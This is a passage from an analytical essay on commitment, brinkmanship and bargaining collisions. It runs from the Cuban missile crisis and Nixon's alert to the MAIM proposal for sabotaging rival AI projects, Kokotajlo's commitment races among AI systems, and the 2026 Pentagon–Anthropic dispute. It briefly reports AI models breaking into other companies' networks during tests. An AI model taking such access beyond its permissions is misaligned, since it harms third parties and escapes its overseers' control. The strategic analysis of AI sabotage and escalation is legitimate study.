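| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.075 |

If one opponent in five is immovable, the usable range of risk runs from 0.1 to 0.2. A risk just above 0.1 makes the threat worth about 4 to its maker, with a 2% chance of disaster overall. Threatening the same opponents with certain disaster would be worth −32. Once more than a third of opponents are immovable, any risk high enough to make the others yield is not worth running.

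Schelling derived both limits algebraically and pointed out that the calculation depends on the special assumption that *h* is the same whatever the risk. This would fit a population of burglars in which some steal for money and would all stop if the penalty were high enough, while the rest steal for fun and would not stop at any penalty. If resolve varies more smoothly, each increase in risk makes a few more opponents give in, and the threatener may have reason to set the risk above the minimum.

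Disaster can also happen before a willing opponent has time to comply. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun, and the driver speeds up dangerously to make him throw it out of the window. They may crash before the hitchhiker works out what is going on. Suppose every opponent in the earlier example would give way if it had time, but the risk of an accident before then is half of *q*. The threat is then worth making only if *q* is below about 0.095, which is too low for the threat to work.

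### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers at first considered only air strikes or an invasion, but most of them came to favor a naval blockade. Kennedy announced the blockade on October 22 and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On October 28, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said he would withdraw them. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

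Dixit and colleagues treat the blockade as brinkmanship. Stopping ships was unlikely to start a nuclear war at once, but it set off events that Kennedy could not fully direct. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, explicitly told the Navy to run a softer blockade than usual, but it mostly followed its standard procedures. On October 27, a Soviet commander in Cuba read his orders more broadly than Moscow had intended and shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to fire on American planes and refused the Soviet ambassador's request to rescind the order.

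People close to the crisis disagreed widely about the danger. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst in one of the working groups, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Kennedy thought it was 20% on the day the blockade began, and others say he later put it between one in three and even. With the payoffs above, and if one opponent in five would never back down, a risk as low as Ellsberg's estimate would be too small to make any opponent yield, while one as high as Kennedy's later estimate would not be worth running. Ellsberg eventually decided that the higher figures were right, because junior staff had not known how much control the leaders were losing.

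Dixit and colleagues also modeled the crisis as a game of Chicken played over 13 days. On each day, either side can concede. If neither does, disaster strikes with a probability that starts at 1%, reaches 20% when the blockade begins and is 75% on October 27. Neither side knows how much the other fears disaster, and a tenth of the possible leaders on each side would never concede. The more fearful leaders concede first, so the longer the crisis lasts, the tougher the remaining leaders are likely to be. By the last two days, the chance that either side concedes is falling while the chance of disaster is still rising.

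In their solution, the crisis ends in disaster about 58% of the time. They say that the inputs are guesses, and the total depends heavily on them. For example, the model makes disaster certain if nobody has conceded by October 28, because American invasion plans would then have gone ahead. The pattern of the last few days is more useful than the total. A leader who waits for the rising risk to force a concession may find that the opponents who would have conceded have already done so.

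The evidence that danger made Khrushchev retreat is mixed. The Soviet leadership decided on October 22, before Kennedy had spoken, that it would not let the crisis lead to war. By October 25 it was willing to trade the missiles for a promise not to invade Cuba, though it kept looking for a better deal. The worst accidents came after that. On the other hand, Khrushchev seems to have demanded more partly because the Navy was letting ships through, which is what we would expect if a lower risk put less pressure on him. Kennedy kept choosing the mildest options he had in the second week. Both men feared a war, but Kennedy at least was mostly trying to reduce the risk.

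Brinkmanship also requires the danger to stop when the opponent complies. The American military chiefs still wanted their air strike after Khrushchev's announcement. If the Soviets had thought that Kennedy couldn't restrain his generals, they would have had nothing to gain by giving in.

### The submarine that neither side's theory included

On October 27, American ships were using practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The American crews didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In Dixit and colleagues' account, three officers had to agree before the submarine's crew could fire it, two did, and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, may have prevented a nuclear war by refusing.

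The testimony gathered by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington, is messier. In 1997, in his only known public account, Arkhipov described what happened after B-59 surfaced that night to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired their cannons past the boat. The lights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who couldn't understand what was happening. Arkhipov said Savitsky could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive and then believed he was at war. Arkhipov said nothing about his own role and avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo.

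Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, said in 2012 that Savitsky did call for a dive and for the torpedo. But a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

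Ketov wasn't aboard B-59, and none of the crew members who later described the order had witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had witnessed it, but he was angry about press revelations that he thought defamed the navy. The famous three-way vote may never have taken place, and nobody can now say how close Savitsky came to firing.

Whichever account is right, the torpedo added to the danger without putting pressure on Washington, which didn't know about it. A leader who plans to run a modest risk should expect to run others that he can't see. The opponent may not see them either, and it decides whether to give way based on the risk it perceives. If the opponent in the worked example thinks *q* is 0.08 when it is 0.15, it will refuse to give way, and both sides will face nearly twice the danger it has allowed for.

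### Nixon's nuclear alert of 1969

In October 1969, President Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert without telling the public. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, argue that he wanted leaders in Moscow and Hanoi to think he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. Nixon believed opponents would make concessions to a president who seemed capable of anything, an idea he called the madman theory. The alert brought no visible concession, and American troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973.

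Nixon had little control over how dangerous the alert was. According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, commanders fought some of the orders, ignored or only partly obeyed others, and carried out others more vigorously than the wording required when this suited their organizations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* adds that even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff didn't know what the alert was for. An officer who doesn't know the purpose of a signal can't judge which parts matter and which are needlessly dangerous.

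Sagan and Suri inferred their explanation from declassified documents. State Department historians had access to the full classified record and still could not give a definitive account. Soviet officials had much less information and would have struggled to work out what Nixon wanted them to do, whereas Kennedy had announced on television what would end the blockade.

### Resolve and military force

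Most theories of brinkmanship describe a contest of resolve in which military power hardly matters. The political scientist Robert Powell added military power to the theory in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). In his model, a challenger chooses how much force to use, and more force helps it win the dispute but raises the risk of nuclear war. Powell's main result is that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

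In a much simpler example with invented numbers, winning is worth 10 to the challenger and nuclear war is worth −200. A small operation succeeds 40% of the time, and a large one 70%. If the defender is resolute, the small operation carries a 1% risk of nuclear war and the large one 5%. If not, neither carries any risk of nuclear war. If the chance that the defender is resolute is *s*, the small operation is worth 4 − 2*s* on average and the large one 7 − 10*s*, so the large one is better only if *s* is below 3/8.

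If the large operation carried a 9% risk instead, it would be better only if *s* were below 3/16. The small operation would still be worth launching against a defender who was certain to resist. Powell similarly finds in his full model that when extra force adds more to the risk of nuclear war, large conflicts become less likely and small ones more likely. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox.

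A challenger therefore wants a way to use force effectively without adding much risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent in a crisis if the challenger has a limited operation that would work without causing the level of escalation it wants to avoid. Advocates of sabotage against dangerous AI projects hope that sabotage is such an operation.

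### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

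Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning in reply to critics. If only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, and the rivals couldn't rely on its assurances that it wouldn't use those weapons. Even its allies would have to worry that it might lose control of the system. A superintelligence project would also be an easy target, because training the best models takes enormous data centers that are hard to put underground, and the chips come through fragile supply chains.

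*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. If the threat works, states avoid provocative projects and nobody has to escalate.

In Schelling's terms, saying it will sabotage a rival's AI project may be a warning rather than a threat, since a state that expects the rival to dominate it might prefer sabotage to doing nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise compare sabotage to preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. A preference for sabotage would remove the usual doubt about whether the state would carry it out. But the saboteur can't control how the victim responds, so China might want to disable an American data center and still not want to risk the war that could follow.

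In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think this risk makes the threat hard to believe. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Those leaders would also have reason to doubt that sabotage would achieve much, since the victim could rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere.

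Another objection, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND. A state that stops its AI program because of the threat loses about as much as it would from sabotage. In the worked example above, the opponent yields because it would lose 10 by yielding and 100 in a disaster. If it also lost 100 by yielding, even certain punishment would give it no reason to yield.

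Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat needn't stop a rival's whole program to be useful. States could tie it to especially dangerous ways of developing AI, and the rival could then switch to safer ones. The rival would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. This is a good answer if the rival can give up the dangerous method and stay competitive, but it is much weaker if that method is the most likely to win. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves call it the most plausible path to dominance.

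### Red lines that are hard to draw and hard to see

The method they have in mind is an "intelligence recursion", in which fully autonomous AI systems carry out AI research and design their successors. They propose it as a red line in response to Wildeford and Delaney, who had argued that AI has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

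Recursion is a much clearer line than "advanced AI", but research can also become autonomous in small steps. Suppose a company's AI systems design and run nearly all of its experiments while a few people approve the results. Its government could say that humans remain in charge, while a rival could argue that their approval is a formality.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the red line has to be exact. American generals have never said precisely how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that a vague line deters, because other countries may not have wanted to attack the grid anyway. Schelling thought that keeping an opponent guessing works when the outcome partly depends on events outside anyone's control. He was much more doubtful about leaving the opponent to guess what the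 threatener would choose to do, as a vague red line does.

Even a clear line is of little use if nobody can see when a rival crosses it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this complaint in *Refining MAIM*, though it credits the proposal with recognizing that states can't be expected to do nothing. The problem is the main subject of Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A satellite can photograph a data center, but not what its chips are computing. David Abecassis adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years.

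They accept that poor visibility could lead to premature attacks, but they blame the race rather than the threat of sabotage. They propose that states let one another verify what happens in their data centers. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws warnings about AI from the history of arms control, starting with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. The two superpowers were stuck on how many on-site inspections to allow each year, with Washington asking for seven and Moscow offering three. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, and activity inside a data center is at least as easy to hide.

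Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a race for superintelligence would tempt states to sabotage one another even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But announcing the threat doesn't necessarily make the race safer, because it gives states a new reason to hide and fortify their projects. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that did this while refusing to negotiate would be showing its hostile intentions, but any company with valuable models also needs to protect them from thieves.

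They also say that if all other communication fails, a country can use early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, and that deterrence works even if the victim can't identify the attacker. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a country whose training runs keep mysteriously failing doesn't know whose line it has crossed or what would make the attacks stop. It may not even know that anyone has attacked it.

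### Accidents in 2026

Two kinds of incident in 2026 suggest how such a crisis could start by mistake. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, relays a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report that spring. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. The headline overstates what happened, since preparing to intercept a ship is still some way from war. But a similar error about a Chinese data center could lead to the premature sabotage that Rehman and colleagues fear.

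Biddle also describes disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. If a model did this to an AI developer in a rival country, that country's government might well take it for deliberate sabotage, especially if it had been told to expect sabotage. The company could explain that the break-in was an accident, but this might not convince the rival government, because the company's own government would say much the same after a real attack.

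Wildeford and Delaney also sketch a different policy, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation against any sabotage, fortify its data centers and make its progress hard to follow. They admit this would be risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. If China had already committed to sabotaging any project that crossed its line, each government would be counting on the other to back down after both had given up the ability to do so.

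## Rival commitments that collide

Schelling's driver wins by throwing away the steering wheel because the other driver can still swerve. If both drivers can throw away their wheels, each has reason to do it first, and if both do, neither can prevent the crash.

In Schelling's story, two final offers collide because they happen to cross in the post. Economists have since shown that such collisions can also result from sensible choices. Each side may do best to try to commit even though it knows the other is trying too.

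### Dividing 100

Suppose A and B have 100 to divide. Before they talk, each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to try to commit itself to a demand for 80, perhaps by telling its supporters that it will accept nothing less. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, the party negotiates as if it had never tried. If only one party is committed, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If neither is, they split the money evenly, and if both are, the talks fail and neither gets anything.

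If B doesn't try, A gets 50 by holding back and 80*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 + 30*q* by trying, so A should try.

If B does try, A can expect 20*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 − 30*q* by holding back. If A tries as well, only A's attempt sticks with probability *q*(1 − *q*), only B's does with the same probability, and neither does with probability (1 − *q*)². A can then expect

80*q*(1 − *q*) + 20*q*(1 − *q*) + 50(1 − *q*)² = 50(1 − *q*²)

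This is more than 50 − 30*q* whenever *q* is below 0.6. In that range, each side should try regardless of what the other does. So both try, and they lose the whole 100 with probability *q*², an average loss of 100*q*². If *q* is 0.5, each expects 37.5, compared with 50 if neither had tried.

| *q* | Each gets if neither tries | Each gets if both try | One holds back while the other tries | One tries while the other holds back |
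|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 48 | 44 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 35 | 65 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 32 | 32 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 18 | 26 | 74 |

Talking it over first wouldn't solve the problem when *q* is below 0.6. Both would gladly agree not to try, but each would then gain by trying in secret.

When *q* is above 0.6, the game becomes Chicken, and A does better by holding back if B is going to try. This helps only if A and B know which of them will hold back. If each chooses at random instead, each tries with probability 0.6/*q* in equilibrium. Each therefore ends up committed 60% of the time, and they collide 36% of the time. More reliable commitments make each side try less often, but the collision rate stays the same.

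The figure of 0.6 depends on how much the losing side keeps. If each side demanded 60 instead of 80, a party that held back would still get 40 from a committed opponent, and trying to commit would be the best choice in every case only if *q* were below 0.2. If each side demanded all 100, a party that held back would get nothing from a committed opponent, so A would have nothing to lose from a collision and should try to commit at any *q* below 1. Moderate demands are safer partly because they give the other side a reason not to commit.

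### When impasse is possible and when it is certain

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) turned Schelling's idea into a formal model. Two bargainers announce their demands at the same time, knowing only how likely the various penalties for backing down are. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each privately learns its own penalty, and both decide at the same time whether to back down. If both penalties turn out to be high, both stand firm and the talks fail.

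Dutta (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that disagreement can happen in this model and, if high costs are unlikely, is possible in every equilibrium. The example of dividing 100 suggests why even weak commitments can do some harm. An attempt that rarely sticks carries little risk, so neither side has a reason to refrain from making one. The average loss is small, though, at 1 out of 100 when *q* is 0.1. Tatur proves something similar for a different model in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, where the outcome approaches a standard compromise as both sides' power to commit falls to zero.

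Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a harsher conclusion in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). In their model, each side can commit to any share or stay flexible, and committing has a small cost. They rule out any strategy that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, then repeat the test on the strategies that remain. If commitments never fail, three outcomes are left. In two of them one side takes everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If each attempt to commit succeeds with a probability *q* below 1, the only outcome left is that both sides demand everything and conflict follows with probability *q*².

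A little doubt about whether commitments will hold makes a collision more likely. If B is certain to be committed to taking everything, A gets nothing either way and may as well avoid the burden of committing. But if B's commitment might fail, A has a reason to commit too, because A gains if B's commitment fails and would get nothing anyway if it holds.

The result is less alarming given how little each side gains by committing. If *q* is 0.99 and the sides have 100 to divide, they will fail to reach agreement about 98% of the time. Each still prefers to commit, but only because it expects 0.995 from committing and 0.5 from staying flexible. If committing cost even 0.5, neither would want to answer the other's demand with a commitment of its own.

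The model also gives the bargainers no second chance. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the clash may be unavoidable if the parties can commit only before the talks begin and can't be sure of succeeding. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments wear off and the parties make new ones. Both parties start with incompatible demands and wait for the other's commitment to lapse, so they reach a deal, but only after a delay. Such a delay seems closer to what happens in most strikes and trade disputes than a permanent breakdown does.

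### Two gates on one road

In *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960), the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss tested what happens when both sides can apply pressure. In each pair of volunteers, one ran an imaginary trucking firm called Acme and the other ran one called Bolt. A trip earned 60 cents minus one cent for every second it took. The firms' shortest routes ran in opposite directions along the same stretch of one-lane road, so if the trucks met there, one had to back up. Each firm also had a private route, but it was so long that using it lost money. Both players could make a profit by taking turns on the one-lane road.

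In some pairs, only Acme had a gate, which it could use to block Bolt from the short road. In others, both firms had gates. The table gives each firm's average result over 20 trips.

| | Acme | Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither has a gate** | +$1.22 | +$0.81 |
| **Only Acme has a gate** | −$1.19 | −$2.87 |
| **Both have gates** | −$4.07 | −$4.69 |

In the experiment, Acme did better than Bolt when only Acme had a gate, but it would have done better still if neither had one. Bolt lost more when it also had a gate, and so could fight back, than when only Acme had one. In the division of 100, by contrast, trying to commit is each side's best choice when *q* is low.

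The money was imaginary, so the players may have cared more about not being pushed around than they would have with real money. A gate is also a threat rather than a commitment, because its owner could open it at any time. If anything, that should have made it easier to stop fighting, but the pairs with two gates still lost nearly nine dollars between them.

### The commitment race

Schelling's bargainers mostly collide by accident, while those in the models of Crawford and of Ellingsen and Miettinen knowingly accept the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, adds that advanced AI systems might rush into colliding commitments before thinking them through.

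His argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. When two such agents meet, the one that has already committed can dictate terms. So each wants to commit as early as possible, even though both would do better to learn more about the world and each other first.

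Committing "early" here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, regardless of clock time. If agents can read or predict each other's reasoning, one that keeps thinking risks learning of a rival's commitment that it then has to work around. Such agents also can't bluff each other, which makes it more tempting to commit for real.

Kokotajlo's main example is two AI systems that each decide, early on, to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Years later they meet and end up at war.

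Two reasonable standards can lead to very different divisions. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because A could hope for 100 and B only for 50. If A has sworn to accept no less than 67 and B no less than 50, they need 117 between them, and each believes it is only resisting a bully.

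One objection is that an intelligent system would see the danger and choose a better commitment, but Kokotajlo replies that the race to commit first pushes it to choose before it is wise enough to do so. Another is that brutal threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. He thinks AI systems could differ because they could make a lasting commitment by changing their own code, prove to others that they had done so, and perhaps be harder to retaliate against. They might also care less about their reputation if they didn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. A third objection is that any system foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

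The reply to the first objection is the weakest, because it assumes that committing early brings an advantage. That is true only if the other agent learns of the commitment and believes it before making its own. If the agents can't yet inspect each other, committing early just gives up options. If they can, they may be able to notice that their commitments will conflict. The race to commit first is most dangerous in between, when an agent can't yet read others' code but expects them to be able to read its code later. Systems that different companies build in secret and release into the same economy might well be in that situation.

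Kokotajlo doesn't claim to be certain that the problem is big. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks readers to imagine that she could really have committed to it.

### Waiting periods and milder collisions

One proposed remedy is a mandatory delay between announcing a commitment and being bound by it. Two parties that had announced incompatible demands would find out while both could still withdraw. This would deal with the case of the crossing letters, and probably with that of the two AI systems that disagree about bargaining solutions, since the systems would have time to notice the difference and compromise.

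A delay helps less with stubbornness. Each side may refuse to withdraw until the last minute in the hope that the other will go first, which is Chicken again. A delay also needs an enforcer, because a party that could bind itself immediately while its rivals had to wait would win. American labor law, for example, generally requires a union or employer that wants to end or change a collective agreement to give 60 days' notice, during which it may not strike or lock workers out. Courts can enforce this because both sides live under the same government. No comparable authority could impose a delay on rival states or on AI systems that had escaped human control.

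In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer consider people who send representatives, such as AI systems, to play a game for them but can't predict how the representatives will play. Before play starts, the people can agree to change their representatives' instructions. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves everyone at least as well off, however the representatives would otherwise have played. The aim is for the representatives to bargain as toughly as before but do less harm if they fail to agree.

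In the division of 100, the parties might agree that if both commitments stick, an arbitrator will give each of them 10 instead of nothing. With *q* at 0.5, each then expects 40 instead of 37.5. But this assumes that the representatives don't become tougher because failure is less painful. They may, since trying to commit is now each side's best choice up to a *q* of 0.75 instead of 0.6. If *q* is 0.7, one side might have held back under the old rules, and the two would have shared the full 100. With the arbitrator, both try, each expects about 30, and nearly 40 of the 100 is lost on average.

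Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by having the representatives play as if the old stakes still applied. A human negotiator who knows that a generous arbitrator is waiting can't easily act as if there were none. Developers may be able to write such an instruction into an AI system's goals, though the other side would need a way to check that it was there.

Kokotajlo's race carries over to human institutions less well than other parts of the theory do. Governments and companies can't rewrite themselves overnight, they usually have to deal with one another again, and their commitments nearly always leave some way out. But they make public promises to different audiences at about the same time, often without knowing how far the other side has committed itself.

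When more than two parties bargain, the outcome also depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models talks in which players can declare that they will reject any offer below some threshold, and each declaration binds with a given probability. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which the players waste some of what they could have shared. No such equilibrium exists under majority rule, presumably because the others can leave out a player who demands too much. International agreements on AI would probably require the consent of every major power, so majority rule may not be available where it would help most.

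### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic each took a public position the other had said it would not accept. American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025, the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, using emails and declarations from both sides.

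Anthropic's terms for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove these limits and add a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

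The department held that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that commanders can't plan if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

Both sides then made it harder for themselves to back down. In a January 9 memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would have broken his published rule and encouraged other suppliers to ask for the same. Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses in democracies. Hegseth could still have amended his memorandum, and Anthropic could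 have rewritten its terms, as it had already done several times, but either change would have been a public retreat.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that the department needs it.

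Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted to. So without the threats, the two sides would simply have parted if they couldn't agree. Hegseth was trying to make failing to agree much worse for Anthropic.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defense. "This decision is final," he wrote. Within hours, OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic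 were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

The two sides were still trading drafts in private. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here." They never signed a deal. Michael may have been too optimistic, but the email suggests the remaining disagreement over wording was smaller than the public one.

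The dispute only partly fits the bargaining models. A collision didn't leave either side with nothing, because Hegseth could turn to other suppliers and Anthropic had plenty of customers outside government. In the example of dividing 100, a less damaging collision makes both sides more willing to try to commit. That may be one reason neither backed down.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company, and the designation under one of the laws. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other, a 2018 procurement security law. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says the judges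 were reluctant to manage military procurement during a war for the sake of one company's finances.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also noted that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

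The D.C. Circuit, however, ruled against Anthropic on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the 2018 law's definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic couldn't switch off an installed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the department would need new versions. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

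On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Going into December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law still stood. It kept Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for the department, while Lin's ruling blocked the broader sanctions.

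The courts also disagreed about why Anthropic had been punished. Lin thought the department was punishing it for going public. The department had tolerated the restrictions for two years, and nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought Anthropic was punished for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential. If Lin is right, the publicity that made Anthropic's position credible also brought on the sanctions, and Anthropic could have refused quietly with much milder consequences. But the department's earlier tolerance is weaker evidence for Lin's view than it seems, because Hegseth had only just made "any lawful use" a condition of every contract.

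### Did holding firm pay?

Anthropic kept both restrictions, and the most damaging sanctions lasted less than a month before Lin blocked them. The government also still wanted the company's technology. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Because Anthropic held out under this much pressure, it should also find it easier to convince others that it will keep its restrictions in future.

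Anthropic lost the Defense Department as a customer. It told the court that the full sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask how the measures would affect them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In the prospectus for its planned share offering, Anthropic still warned of lost revenue and damage to its reputation, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported in October.

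Holding firm looks like a better financial decision in hindsight than it did on February 26. When Amodei refused, he couldn't have known that a judge would block most of the sanctions within weeks, and the company had good reason to fear losing billions. A smaller company with the same legal arguments might have gone out of business before it could make them in court.

It is harder to argue that Anthropic's stand limited what the military does with AI. The department had another supplier the same day, and Anthropic's terms never bound anyone else's models. The appeals ruling may even have made it riskier for other companies to insist on limits. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA complains that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Henderson warned that whoever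 replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The collision also hurt the department. It has to replace a model whose "exquisite capabilities" Hegseth had praised to Amodei in person, and a federal judge has found that the department broke the law. But it buys AI from many companies, all of which saw what happened to the one that refused. Like Gauthier's firm that retaliates against every price cut, the department may lose by carrying out this threat and still gain from a reputation for carrying out its threats.

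## Pledges that others exploit

Anthropic's restrictions bound nobody else, so OpenAI could make its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Every unilateral pledge, one that holds whatever others do, carries some risk of this kind, because rivals know what its maker will do and can plan around it.

In Chicken, A wins by making it impossible for itself to swerve. Suppose A instead makes a binding promise to swerve. In the earlier table, B then gets 3 by swerving and 4 by driving on. Fear of a crash might have made B swerve, but the promise removes that risk, so she drives on and A gets 2.

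The same promise can work if each side presses ahead mainly out of fear. Suppose two countries would each get 4 if neither built a new weapon and 2 if both did, while a country that built it alone would get 3 and the other 0. If B expects A to build, B builds too (2 against 0). If B believes A's promise not to build, B does better by holding back too (4 against 3). The promise backfires when the rival had been holding back out of fear.

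### How rivals take advantage

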